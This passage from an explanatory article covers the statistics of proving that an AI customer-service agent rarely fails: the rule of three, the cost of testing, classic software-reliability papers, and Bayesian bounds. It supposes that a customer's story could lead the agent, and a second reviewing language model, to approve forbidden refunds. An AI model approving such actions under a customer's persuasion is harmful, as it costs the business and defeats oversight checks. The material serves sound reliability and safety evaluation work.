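For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%.

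| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 410 years |

The shop could run the tests in parallel, but 30,000 runs would cost $60,000 to $90,000 at the $2 to $3 per run of MarginLab's coding tasks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 runs. To have a 90% chance of 30,000 clean runs, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000, which is far better than the target. The count also restarts with every new model or prompt, so a four-year test would probably never finish.

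The rule also assumes that the runs resemble real use, but repeating one wording does not ensure this. Drawing the runs from real traffic solves that problem, but the sample can still be too small to show rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

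Software engineers debated the limits of reliability testing long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no realistic test could confirm such a rate. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as confirming the final rate.

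Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If an operator starts with no view about the failure rate (the Beta(1, 1) prior) and sees n clean runs, the chance that the next n runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, so a year without a disaster gives only about even odds of another. To conclude much more, the operator needs strong grounds for confidence before testing starts. They considered evidence from the development process, similar products and mathematical proof, and doubted that it could support the most extreme claims.

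### Combining tests with other evidence

The shop's target of 1 in 10,000 is far less extreme than one in a billion hours, so other evidence can help more. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky requests more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose the disastrous refunds happen only when a customer claims to be a member of staff, as 1% of customers do. After 300 clean runs with such customers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for that group and 1 in 10,000 for all requests. But if the agent can make the same mistake with other customers, those 300 runs won't reveal it, and the bound for all requests doesn't hold.

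A second safeguard also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the agent attempts 5% of the forbidden refunds that customers request, and a rule in the payment software blocks all but one in 500 of those attempts. The shop then pays one in 10,000 of the forbidden refunds requested. Confirming the rule's failure rate takes only about 1,500 trials without a failure, and these don't require running the language model.

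Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because the multiplication assumes that the agent and the safeguard fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, if the safeguard is a second language model that reviews refunds, a customer's story that leads the first model to approve a refund may lead the second to approve it too. A rule that compares two dates isn't affected by the story, but it can still wrongly approve a refund if the order date in the database is wrong.

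Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, combines tests with prior confidence while assuming the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers have inspected the payment rule and are 90% sure that it makes the disastrous refund impossible. The worst case for the remaining 10% is a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is unacceptable is

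0.1q / (0.9 + 0.1q), with q = 0.9999^n

If engineers are 90% sure at the start that the failure rate is zero, the chance that it is above 1 in 10,000 falls to 5% after about 7,500 clean runs, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. This reduction in testing disappears if they are 90% sure only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The true rate could then be just under the limit or just over it, and clean runs are almost equally likely in both cases, so testing would hardly change the 90%.
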